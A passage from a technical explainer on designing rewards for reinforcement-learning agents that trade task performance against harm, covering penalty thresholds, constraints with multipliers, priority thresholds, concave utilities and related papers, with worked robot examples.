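The rewritten reward often works only if the agent knows its past returns. Suppose a day's score is the number of parcels delivered if the robot breaks at most one thing, and zero otherwise. By midday the robot has delivered 10 parcels, and there is an even chance that it has broken something. In the afternoon it can take a fast route, which delivers 10 more parcels but has an even chance of breaking one thing, or a slow route, which delivers 4 more and breaks nothing.

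| Broken by midday | Average score, fast route | Average score, slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 14 |
| One thing | 10 | 14 |

The corridor looks the same in both cases, but the right choice differs. A robot that doesn't know what happened in the morning averages 15 if it always takes the fast route and 14 if it always takes the slow one. If it knows, it averages 17. Vamplew and colleagues therefore say that when chance affects the outcome, the agent's state must include the returns it has accumulated for each objective. Without chance, the agent can plan the whole run in advance and needs to know only which step it has reached.

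They argue that an agent with this information might as well learn from the separate rewards directly. That is a reasonable point about design, but in making it they concede that a single reward can work.

No scalar reward, however, can express a designer's preference for a high product of the two *average* returns. With the earlier returns of (3, 0) and (0, 3), this designer strictly prefers a coin toss between the two policies, which scores 2.25, to either policy alone, which scores zero. Under any scalar reward, the coin toss earns the average of what the two policies earn, so it can tie with the better one but never beat it. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent that learns from separate rewards can aim for either kind of score, on single runs or on averages.

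Silver and colleagues are right when a designer scores complete runs and wants the highest average score, provided the agent can keep track of what the score depends on. Their remark about weighted combinations doesn't establish this, because many scores of complete runs aren't weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues have shown that weighted sums are too narrow and that more general scalar rewards have practical drawbacks.

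One drawback of a single reward is that the agent has to learn a new policy if people's priorities change, while a multi-objective agent can learn policies for many priorities in advance. Vamplew and colleagues concede that this usually takes more computation. In a 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar rewards may be a poor fit for AI systems that have to serve people with conflicting values.

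### A penalty large enough to rule out harm

Some designers want an extreme outcome. For example, they may want an agent never to cause serious injury, however valuable its task is. A fixed weight can guarantee this under certain conditions.

Suppose at least one policy never causes harm. Let G be the most task return that any unsafe policy can gain over the best safe one, and suppose every unsafe policy causes harm with probability at least p. If each run with harm costs λ points, an unsafe policy's lead over the best safe policy is at most

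G − λp.

When λ > G/p, this is negative, so every optimal policy is safe. With G = 100 and p = 0.01, any λ above 10,000 is enough. The bound on excess harm in Certifiable Safe RLHF has the same form.

The shape of the tradeoff curve doesn't matter here, but p has to be above zero. On the curve S = 1 − T², the agent can make harm as small as it likes by doing less of the task. Its best choice is T = 1/(2λ), which approaches zero as λ rises but never reaches it. If the agent instead randomises between a safe policy and an unsafe one, it can also make the risk tiny, but its gain shrinks in the same proportion, so using the unsafe policy at all still isn't worthwhile.

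G/p is often larger than necessary, because the policy with the largest gain may not be the one with the smallest risk. λ only has to exceed the highest ratio of gain to risk among the unsafe policies. Suppose one unsafe policy gains 100 points with a 50% chance of harm, and another gains 1 point with a 1% chance. The first becomes worse than the safe policy when λ passes 200, and the second when λ passes 100, so any λ above 200 is enough, although G/p is 10,000.

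Overestimating p is more dangerous than overestimating G. At λ = 10,000, a policy that gains 100 points and causes harm once in 100,000 runs loses only 0.1 points on average, so the agent chooses it over the safe policy. A designer could run thousands of tests without ever seeing the harm.

### When every useful policy carries some risk

The same penalty has a very different effect if the only perfectly safe policy is to do nothing. Suppose inaction scores 0 and a useful policy earns T points with a probability q of harm. The useful policy is better only if

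q < T/λ.

If the task is worth 100 points and the penalty for harm, λ, is 10,000, acting beats doing nothing only when the risk of harm is below 1%. A robot with a 2% risk scores 100 − 200 = −100 on average, so it should stay parked. Raising λ to 1,000,000 to guard against rarer harms lowers the acceptable risk to one in 10,000. Doing nothing is optimal whenever λ is above the highest ratio of task reward T to risk q among the useful policies.

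If a designer literally wants no harm, they should accept this result, since no other policy meets the requirement. A designer who finds it absurd would accept some risk in return for useful work, as most people do with driving, where even a very careful driver can crash. That designer needs either a penalty weight that reflects the acceptable tradeoff, as in the earlier calculation of kilometres per crash, or a risk limit above zero.

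### ROSARL's estimate of the smallest sufficient penalty

A designer rarely knows G and p. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a similar formula from properties of the environment and then had the agent estimate the penalty as it learned. They study tasks in which every run ends either in a safe goal or in an unsafe state, such as lava. Their penalty for reaching an unsafe state is

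(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. (If this is smaller than the worst ordinary reward, they use that reward instead.) D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any starting state. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, they find the state where the two policies' chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences. The product of D and the range of rewards limits how much one policy can gain over another, like G, and C takes the place of p.

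In the smallest example, the agent can reach the safe goal in two steps or the unsafe state in one, and each step carries a penalty of 1 point. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the agent goes there because it is closer. The formula gives a threshold of 1 × 2 / 1 = 2, and any penalty larger than 2 does make the safe route optimal. When the agent can get stuck partway along the safe route, that route takes longer on average, so the penalty has to be larger.

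Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a penalty above this value makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are. Their claim that any smaller penalty fails is too strong for individual tasks. For example, if a task gives 1 point for reaching the safe goal and no other reward, the agent has reason to avoid the lava without any penalty.

"Safe" here means having the lowest possible chance of harm, which may be well above zero. The proof also assumes that an agent that never finishes loses an unlimited number of points, which rules out the parked robot. Putting safety first in this sense means that the agent gives up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk. A delivery robot with this priority would take an hour's detour to lower its chance of a collision from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,100,000.

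D and C are hard to measure, so in practice the agent sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest returns it has predicted so far. It receives this penalty in place of the usual reward when it reaches an unsafe state. Accidents lower its predictions, which raises the penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It also grew when more of the moves were random, as the formula predicts.

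They then tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, where touching one ended the run. Three existing methods still failed fairly often, even though two of them used constraints to try to keep harm at zero. The estimated penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns. In the original version of the task, where the robot could touch a hazard and carry on, the method still caused less harm than the others but struggled to earn reward. The theory doesn't cover that version. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, though the researchers point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

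### Weights that make every optimal policy ethical

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved a similar guarantee for good conduct more generally. Their agent's reward is

task + w × (norms + praise),

where the norms term is negative when the agent breaks a rule and the praise term is positive when it does something admirable. They call a policy ethical if it does as well as possible on both terms. Their theorem is that if such a policy exists, a large enough w makes every optimal policy ethical, and also the best at the task among ethical policies.

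The proof resembles the one for G/p. An unethical policy may be better at the task, but it scores lower on ethics, so a high enough weight on ethics makes it worse overall than the ethical policy. In a finite problem, only finitely many deterministic policies need checking, so the largest weight needed for any unethical policy rules them all out. The theorem doesn't apply if the two ethical terms conflict, for example if the agent can do something admirable only by breaking a rule.

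Their example is a game in which garbage blocks the agent's way. The agent can throw it aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin. Three policies are optimal at some weight:

| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside without care | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
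| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

A weight of 0.5 would select the compromise in the middle row, so the designers choose the extreme deliberately. This choice reduces the task return to about an eighth of its highest value. The G/p rule would also have worked. The largest task gain over the bin policy is 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08 and the smallest ethical shortfall is 2.4, so any w above 1.7 is enough. The exact threshold is lower because the policy with the largest gain also has by far the largest shortfall.

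Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the threshold before the agent starts learning. Their algorithm needs a full description of the environment and finds the policies that are best at some weight. If there are n such policies, this takes roughly n log n times as long as solving the problem for one reward. They then set w just above the threshold, at 0.71, and an ordinary learning algorithm found the bin policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that they use the smallest sufficient weight to interfere with learning as little as possible. The lava experiments suggest this is wise, since penalties well above the threshold slowed learning there.

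In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended the guarantee to several agents that learn together. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extended it to several moral values ranked in order of importance. In one example, a self-driving vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task).

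In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object that a ranking gives values the same relative importance in every situation, an idea most philosophers reject. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than another person's welfare. They also object to counting achievement as a moral value. If the designer ranks achievement above another value, the agent will sometimes put its task ahead of acting morally.

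A designer can partly answer the first objection by making the rewards depend on the situation, so that breaking a dinner promise carries no penalty when a child is drowning. The guarantee still holds, but the designer has to weigh the values in advance for each kind of situation, and the proof can't establish whether those judgements are right.

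## Reward designs that make a compromise optimal

No fixed weight selects a compromise on the inward-bending curve S = (1 − T)², so a designer who wants one has to change the form of the reward. The designer can set a required level for one objective, rank the objectives by priority, or make each extra unit of an objective count for less than the last. Any of these can make a compromise optimal on this curve, but all are harder to train on than a weighted sum.

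### A required level

Suppose the designer asks the agent to do as much of the task as it can while keeping S at 0.25 or higher. Safety falls as T rises, so the agent raises T until (1 − T)² = 0.25, which gives T = 0.5. This is the half-speed robot, which scored worst under a weighted sum with λ = 1.

The designer can choose a compromise by changing the required level, which was not possible by changing λ. Requiring S to be at least s gives T = 1 − √s, so raising s from 0.25 to 0.36 lowers T from 0.5 to 0.4, and every point on the curve is best for some s. Similarly, in the delivery robot's table, no weight makes Hurried optimal, but a limit of seven breakages a day does, because Hurried delivers the most parcels within that limit.

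The best solution depends on whether the requirement applies to every run or only to the average. A robot that drives at full speed on three days out of four and stays parked on the fourth has an average S of 0.25 and an average T of 0.75. It meets the average requirement and does more work than the half-speed robot, so it is the better solution under that requirement, although its behaviour is extreme every day.

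### How the multiplier works

Most algorithms for constrained problems turn the constraint back into a weighted sum and then adjust the weight. For this example, the agent maximises

T + λ(S − 0.25),

and after each round of training the algorithm updates λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(0.25 − S)),

where α is a small step size. The weight rises while the agent falls short of the required safety and drops when the agent exceeds it. A weight that adjusts in this way is a *multiplier*. Safe RLHF used one to train its language model.

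The rule works well on the outward-bulging curve S = 1 − T². The best T is 1/(2λ), so the agent's behaviour changes smoothly with λ. The multiplier can settle at about 0.58, where T is about 0.87 and S is exactly 0.25.

On the inward-bending curve, training with a multiplier doesn't settle. Ambadkar and colleagues note that this training is still linear scalarization, with weights that change over time. At any moment, therefore, the agent heads for one end of the curve. Suppose α is 0.1, λ starts at 0.01, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. At full speed S is 0, so λ rises by 0.025 per update. After 40 updates it reaches 1.01 and the robot parks. S is now 1, so the next update lowers λ by 0.075, to 0.935, and the robot returns to full speed. Three more updates bring λ back to 1.01, and the cycle repeats.

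Over each cycle of four rounds, the robot averages T = 0.75 and S = 0.25, which meets the requirement exactly, but it never drives at half speed. If a developer stops training at a random moment, there is a three in four chance that the robot has no safety at all and a one in four chance that it never moves. This is hard to see in a plot of λ, which stays between 0.935 and 1.01 and seems to have converged. Reducing α narrows that range further, but the robot still alternates between the two extremes.

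An agent that learns in small steps swings more slowly and more widely. Once parked, it gains from speeding up slightly only when λ is below 0.5, and at T = 0.8 it gains from slowing down slightly only when λ is above 2.5, so λ has to move well past 1 in each direction before the behaviour reverses. If the agent reaches T = 1 exactly, a tiny reduction in speed never improves the score, however large λ becomes, because it prevents almost no harm. Only a larger exploratory change can move the agent away from that point.

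If long-run averages are good enough, the agent can avoid this by continuing to adjust its weights after deployment, as in the monitoring problem. If every run has to be acceptable, the designer can use the one-sided penalty described earlier, which makes T = 0.5 optimal on this curve when λ is large enough. An easier option is to save copies of the policy throughout training, test each one and keep the best copy that meets the requirement. A policy that changes gradually will pass through the middle of the range at some point, but training does nothing to make it especially good there.

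A multiplier also can't satisfy an impossible requirement. If the safest available policy reaches only S = 0.2 and the requirement is higher, the update raises λ forever, and the agent gives up as much task performance as it takes to gain the last bit of safety.

### A robot trained only on constraints

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the main reward altogether. They wanted a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up from any starting pose without damaging itself. They wrote the whole task as requirements:

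- at the end, each leg's joint angle and extension must be within 0.001 radians and 0.001 metres of the target
- the robot must not fall over
- its body must not touch the floor
- its hip joints must not turn faster than 2 radians per second
- at the end, its body must be level

Each requirement had its own multiplier, which started at zero and changed every 5,000 training steps. These multipliers replaced the weights that people choose by hand in an ordinary reward.

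The weights changed a great deal during training. The weight for falling over levelled off early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The weights for the pose, floor contact and joint speed kept growing. The weight for being level rose until the middle of training, then fell once the robot had learned to finish level. Under the update rule, a weight can fall only when the robot does better than required. The robot can't do better than a requirement that something never happen, such as touching the floor, so the weight on that kind of requirement can only rise or stay the same. In effect, training searches for a penalty large enough to rule out that harm.

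For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues trained the robot with five hand-designed rewards, each combining a pose score with a penalty of 1 for falling. None of these rewards got the robot to the upright pose. The constrained version reached it even with only the requirements on pose and falling, which they used to make the comparison fair. With all five requirements, the constrained version also got the physical robot to stand up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

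This result is probably better evidence about learning than about which policy is optimal under each reward. One of the hand-designed rewards was exactly the final pose score that the researchers used to compare the results. The constrained robot had the highest pose score and stood up without falling, so it would have scored higher under that reward than the robot trained on it. Training had failed to find the best policy for that reward, as with the legged robots that learned to stand still. Ishihara and colleagues avoid claiming that no reward could have worked.

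The requirements still competed with each other. Adding the last three cut the robot's final tilt from about 4 and 6 degrees in its two directions to less than 0.1, and its highest joint speed from 3.0 to 1.7 radians per second, but it also lowered the average pose score from 0.925 to 0.896. The method also depends on a target level, which some tasks don't naturally have. The paper's example is making a robot walk as fast as possible, which would need an ordinary reward as well.

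### Thresholds in order of priority

A designer can also rank the objectives. In their 2018 paper on human-aligned AI, Vamplew and colleagues favoured non-linear rules for choosing between actions, including rules that use such a ranking. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering* sets a target level for every objective except the last. The agent compares its options on the most important objective, ignoring any amount above the target, and moves on to the next objective only to break a tie.

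On the inward-bending curve, with a safety target of 0.25, the agent first compares policies by min(S, 0.25). A policy with T = 0.6 has S = 0.16, so it loses to any policy that reaches the target. Every policy with T up to 0.5 ties at 0.25. The agent breaks the tie by choosing the policy with the highest T, which is again T = 0.5.

When the target is out of reach, this rule works better than a constraint. If no policy gets above S = 0.2, no policy satisfies the constraint, but the ordering still ranks them all and puts the safest first. However, an agent below the target would give up the entire task for a safety gain of 0.001, while one above it wouldn't give up anything for more safety.

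To learn with this rule, an agent separately estimates the future return on each objective and applies the ordering whenever it chooses an action. *gTLO* notes that the basic version is suitable only when runs end and the objectives with thresholds give reward only at the end. Otherwise the agent must account for what has already happened. For example, if a delivery robot has a limit of seven breakages a day and has already broken five things, it must compare its expected breakages for the rest of the day with two, not seven.

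The ordering can also stall an agent while it is learning. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) tested it in Breakable Bottles, a small game in which an agent carries bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. An agent holding two bottles may drop one at any step, and the dropped bottle breaks. The agent loses safety points for bottles on the floor and earns task points for deliveries. Early in training, the agent makes many random moves, so every way of finishing the job looks too risky. It can't put a bottle down safely either, so it stops making progress. In some runs its task score levelled off at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until about episode 4,000. By the end of training it had learned the best policy.

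A hard threshold also magnifies the effect of small errors in the agent's estimates. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions that return (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The score is the second number, minus 100 if the first number isn't above 8.8. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example works only with 8.8.) The first action scores 5 and the second scores −94. If the agent overestimates the 8.5 by 0.5, the second action appears to pass the threshold and score 6, so the agent picks it and loses 99 points. Under a weighted sum, an error that adds 0.5 to one action's score can make the agent lose at most 0.5 points.

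### Diminishing returns

A threshold changes the value of safety all at once. A smoother option is a *concave utility*, a formula in which each extra unit of an objective adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example. If the agent maximises √T + √S on the curve S = (1 − T)², then √S is 1 − T, so the score is

√T + 1 − T.

The slope of the score is 1/(2√T) − 1, which is zero at T = 0.25. There S is 0.5625 and the score is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, compared with 1 at either end. The slope decreases as T increases, so this is the maximum.

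The geometry explains why this works. If we plot √T and √S on the axes instead of T and S, the same outcomes lie on the curve √S = 1 − (√T)². This is the outward-bulging curve from earlier, and a weighted sum can select any point on it. The weight works as a dial again. With a score of √T + w√S, the best T is 1/(4w²) for any w of at least 0.5:

| Weight w on √S | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
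| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

Not every concave utility makes a compromise optimal. If the agent maximises T^0.8 + S^0.8, the best tradeoff on this curve is at about T = 0.035, which is still close to an extreme. In the delivery robot's table, no weight w makes Hurried optimal even with square roots. With both objectives scaled by their ranges, Hurried beats Steady only when w is below 0.27 and beats Rush only when w is above 0.33. A constraint is a more direct way to get one particular compromise.

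### Soft maximin agents

Smith and colleagues looked for utilities that would protect an agent's worst-performing objective without making it indifferent to the others. *Maximin* means making the lowest value as high as possible, and they call their approach a soft version of it. Their preferred utility turns the value x of each objective into

ln(x + 1), when x is above zero, and

1 − e^(−x), when x is zero or less,

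and adds up the results. A gain of 3 is worth about 1.4, while a loss of 3 counts for −19, so the agent works hardest on whichever objective is furthest below zero.

One test uses a row of three squares. Each step on the food square adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink square adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The square in between slowly drains both. A plain sum gives 0.01 per step on the food square and 0.002 per step on the drink square, so moving between them earns less than staying on food. The plain-sum agent settled on a single resource. The soft maximin agent, which kept a fading record of what it had collected, spent 57% of its time on drink, 11% on food and the rest moving between them. That is about 5.3 steps on drink for each step on food. Apart from the small drain in the middle, any ratio between 4.5 and 5.6 keeps both resources from running down.

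The shape of the utility above zero also matters. Smith and colleagues added a gold square and compared their agent with one that used an older utility, which levels off at a maximum. When each visit to the gold square was worth 16 times the original food reward, their agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps there, compared with 40 for the other agent. Beyond a certain value, the other agent visited the gold square less often as the gold became more valuable, because it already had nearly all the utility that gold could give it.

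They also ran games in which an agent should finish a job without causing side effects. Besides Breakable Bottles, these included Doors, where the agent should close the doors it opens, and Sokoban, where it should avoid pushing a box into a corner. They trained each agent with the original rewards and then with either the task reward or the safety reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, for a total of nine settings per game. The table gives the number of settings in which the trained agent's average score came within a point of the best possible.

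| Game | Plain sum | Soft maximin | Priority thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Doors | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3 | 7 |

For the plain sum, multiplying the safety reward by 10 is the same as making the penalty weight ten times as high. The plain sum did well at some setting in every game, so a suitable fixed weight existed and these games didn't require a nonlinear design. The advantage of soft maximin and the threshold method is that they tolerate a wider range of scales. Soft maximin did badly in Sokoban, averaging 4.4 out of 40 at the original scale, where the threshold method scored 40. But it learned Breakable Bottles faster than the threshold method, averaging 6.5 over all of training compared with 1.8.

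Whether a concave utility favors a compromise depends on the scale of the objectives, even in theory. On the curve S = (1 − T)², with T and S between 0 and 1, the soft maximin score at both ends is ln 2, or about 0.69, while half speed scores only 0.63. The agent still chooses an extreme because the logarithm is nearly straight over such a short range. If the designer records both objectives as percentages, from 0 to 100, the best tradeoff is at about T = 0.33. Smith and colleagues designed the utility for values between about −3 and 3, and suggest that future versions should rescale each objective first. The scale has to be large enough for the utility to bend noticeably between the two ends of the curve.

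A Chebyshev score measures an outcome by its largest shortfall from a target. With equal weights and both targets at 1, T = 0.38 would score best on this curve. However, the method gave unstable results in Deep Sea Treasure.

### Scoring each run or the average

A nonlinear utility can favor a compromise or a gamble, depending on whether the designer applies it before or after averaging over days. If the designer applies √T + √S to each day, the robot that tosses a fair coin each morning between full speed and staying parked scores 1 every day, so its average is also 1. The steady policy at T = 0.25 scores 1.25 and wins. If the designer first averages the returns to (0.5, 0.5) and then applies the utility, the coin toss scores 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. This beats the steady policy, and no other policy does better.

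The literature calls the per-run version *expected scalarised return* and the version based on averages *scalarised expected return*. The two are always equal with a weighted sum, so a designer who has only used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them. Ding and colleagues illustrate when averages are the right choice with a commuter who wants a short journey on average and can put up with an occasional bad day.

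If the designer added the square roots to prevent reckless days, applying the utility to the average can defeat that purpose, because an agent that alternates between recklessness and inactivity gets the top score. A deterministic policy avoids this only if the agent can't use memory to alternate between days.

### Why nonlinear scores are harder to learn

Standard algorithms rely on rewards that add up from step to step, but the square root of a total is generally not the sum of the square roots of its parts. Two deliveries are worth √2 ≈ 1.41 together, but scoring each separately and adding the results gives 2. The agent therefore has to remember its past returns, which gives it many more situations to learn about.

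When chance affects outcomes and the designer scores the average, that record isn't enough. Ding and colleagues show this with Space Traders, a game with two decisions. A spaceship flies to another planet and back, and for each leg it can go direct, take an indirect route or teleport. Faster options are riskier. The agent should minimise average travel time while completing at least 88% of its trips. The best policy is to fly direct on the outward leg and take the indirect route back.

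The agent decides how to return only after it has arrived safely, and a safe arrival looks the same by either route, so it has no record of the risk it took on the way out. It chooses the direct return because that leg succeeds more than 88% of the time by itself. Given that choice, it has to take the indirect route out to keep the whole trip above 88%, which makes it slower than the best policy. To find the best policy, the agent would need to take into account the trips on which it never arrived.

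In 20 training runs, a standard method of this type, multi-objective Q-learning, found the best policy once. Gradually reducing the learning rate made its estimates more stable, and it then learned the same second-best policy in all 20 runs. Ding and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They subtracted a point when the ship was lost, which let the agent see the risk of each outward route. It then found the best policy in all 20 runs, but failed when they changed the game so that the loss came one step later.
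- They gave the agent statistics about its other trips. This also worked every time on the original game, but failed when they altered the travel times so that a different policy was best.
- They had the agent commit to a complete policy before each trip and learn the average result of each one. This found the best policy in all but one of the runs across every version of the game.

The third remedy isn't practical for larger problems. Space Traders has nine deterministic policies, but a game with three actions in each of ten states has 59,049. Even in Space Traders, the remedy became unreliable when the learning rate stayed high. In one run, a lucky streak led the agent to temporarily rate flying direct both ways as the best policy, although it is too risky to meet the 88% requirement.

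The failure occurs only when a nonlinear score, chance and averaging are combined, and many existing methods avoid at least one of these. Ding and colleagues suggest that future work try algorithms that adjust the whole policy at once instead of estimating each action's value separately. PPO, one of the most common training algorithms, does this, but nonlinear scores have caused problems for it too.

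PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the action's probability. In February 2026, Ambadkar and colleagues described four attempts to build a nonlinear score into it:

- One put more emphasis on whichever objective was doing worst. A mild version behaved like a weighted sum, and a strong version made training unstable.
- One pulled the agent towards good tradeoffs it had found earlier. The pull was the same for every action in a given state, so it didn't help the agent tell good actions from bad ones.
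- One gave more weight to an objective the closer it was to its worst known value. Early in training, small errors in the agent's estimates caused large swings in the weights.
- One used the nonlinear score only while PPO's limit wasn't active, which made the weights jump whenever an objective crossed that boundary.

They blame every failure on a conflict with PPO, whose limit on each update assumes that the objectives' weights stay fixed while it calculates the update. These designs keep changing the weights. This explanation is plausible, but they give no measurements for the failed versions, so it's hard to tell how bad the failures were or whether more tuning would have helped. They also tested only PPO. Their own method keeps the weighted sum, and they acknowledge that it can't reach compromises where the tradeoff curve bends inward.

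### Choosing a design

These costs are a good reason to start with the simplest design that could work. For a task and one kind of harm, a designer can go through the options in this order:

1. **Fixed weight.** Use one if a unit of harm always cancels the same amount of the task, and accept an extreme if that is the result. A fixed weight is also enough if the hand-built policy test finds a weight that selects the compromise you want.
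2. **Constraint.** Use one if somebody can name an acceptable level of harm, such as seven breakages a day. Decide whether it applies to each run or to the average. If each run counts and the curve may bend inward, use a penalty that starts at the limit instead of an ordinary multiplier. Then test the exact policy you plan to deploy, because the average over training may hide a policy that is reckless or does nothing.
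3. **Priority threshold.** Use one if the required level may be out of reach and you want the agent to get as close to it as possible, or if there are several requirements and some clearly matter more than others. Set the threshold slightly stricter than you need, so that small errors in the agent's estimates don't take it over the real limit.
4. **Concave utility.** Use one if nobody can name a level, but people agree that each extra unit matters less than the last. Put the objectives on a common scale, and calculate the scores of a few known policies before training. If an extreme still comes out on top, the utility needs to bend more.
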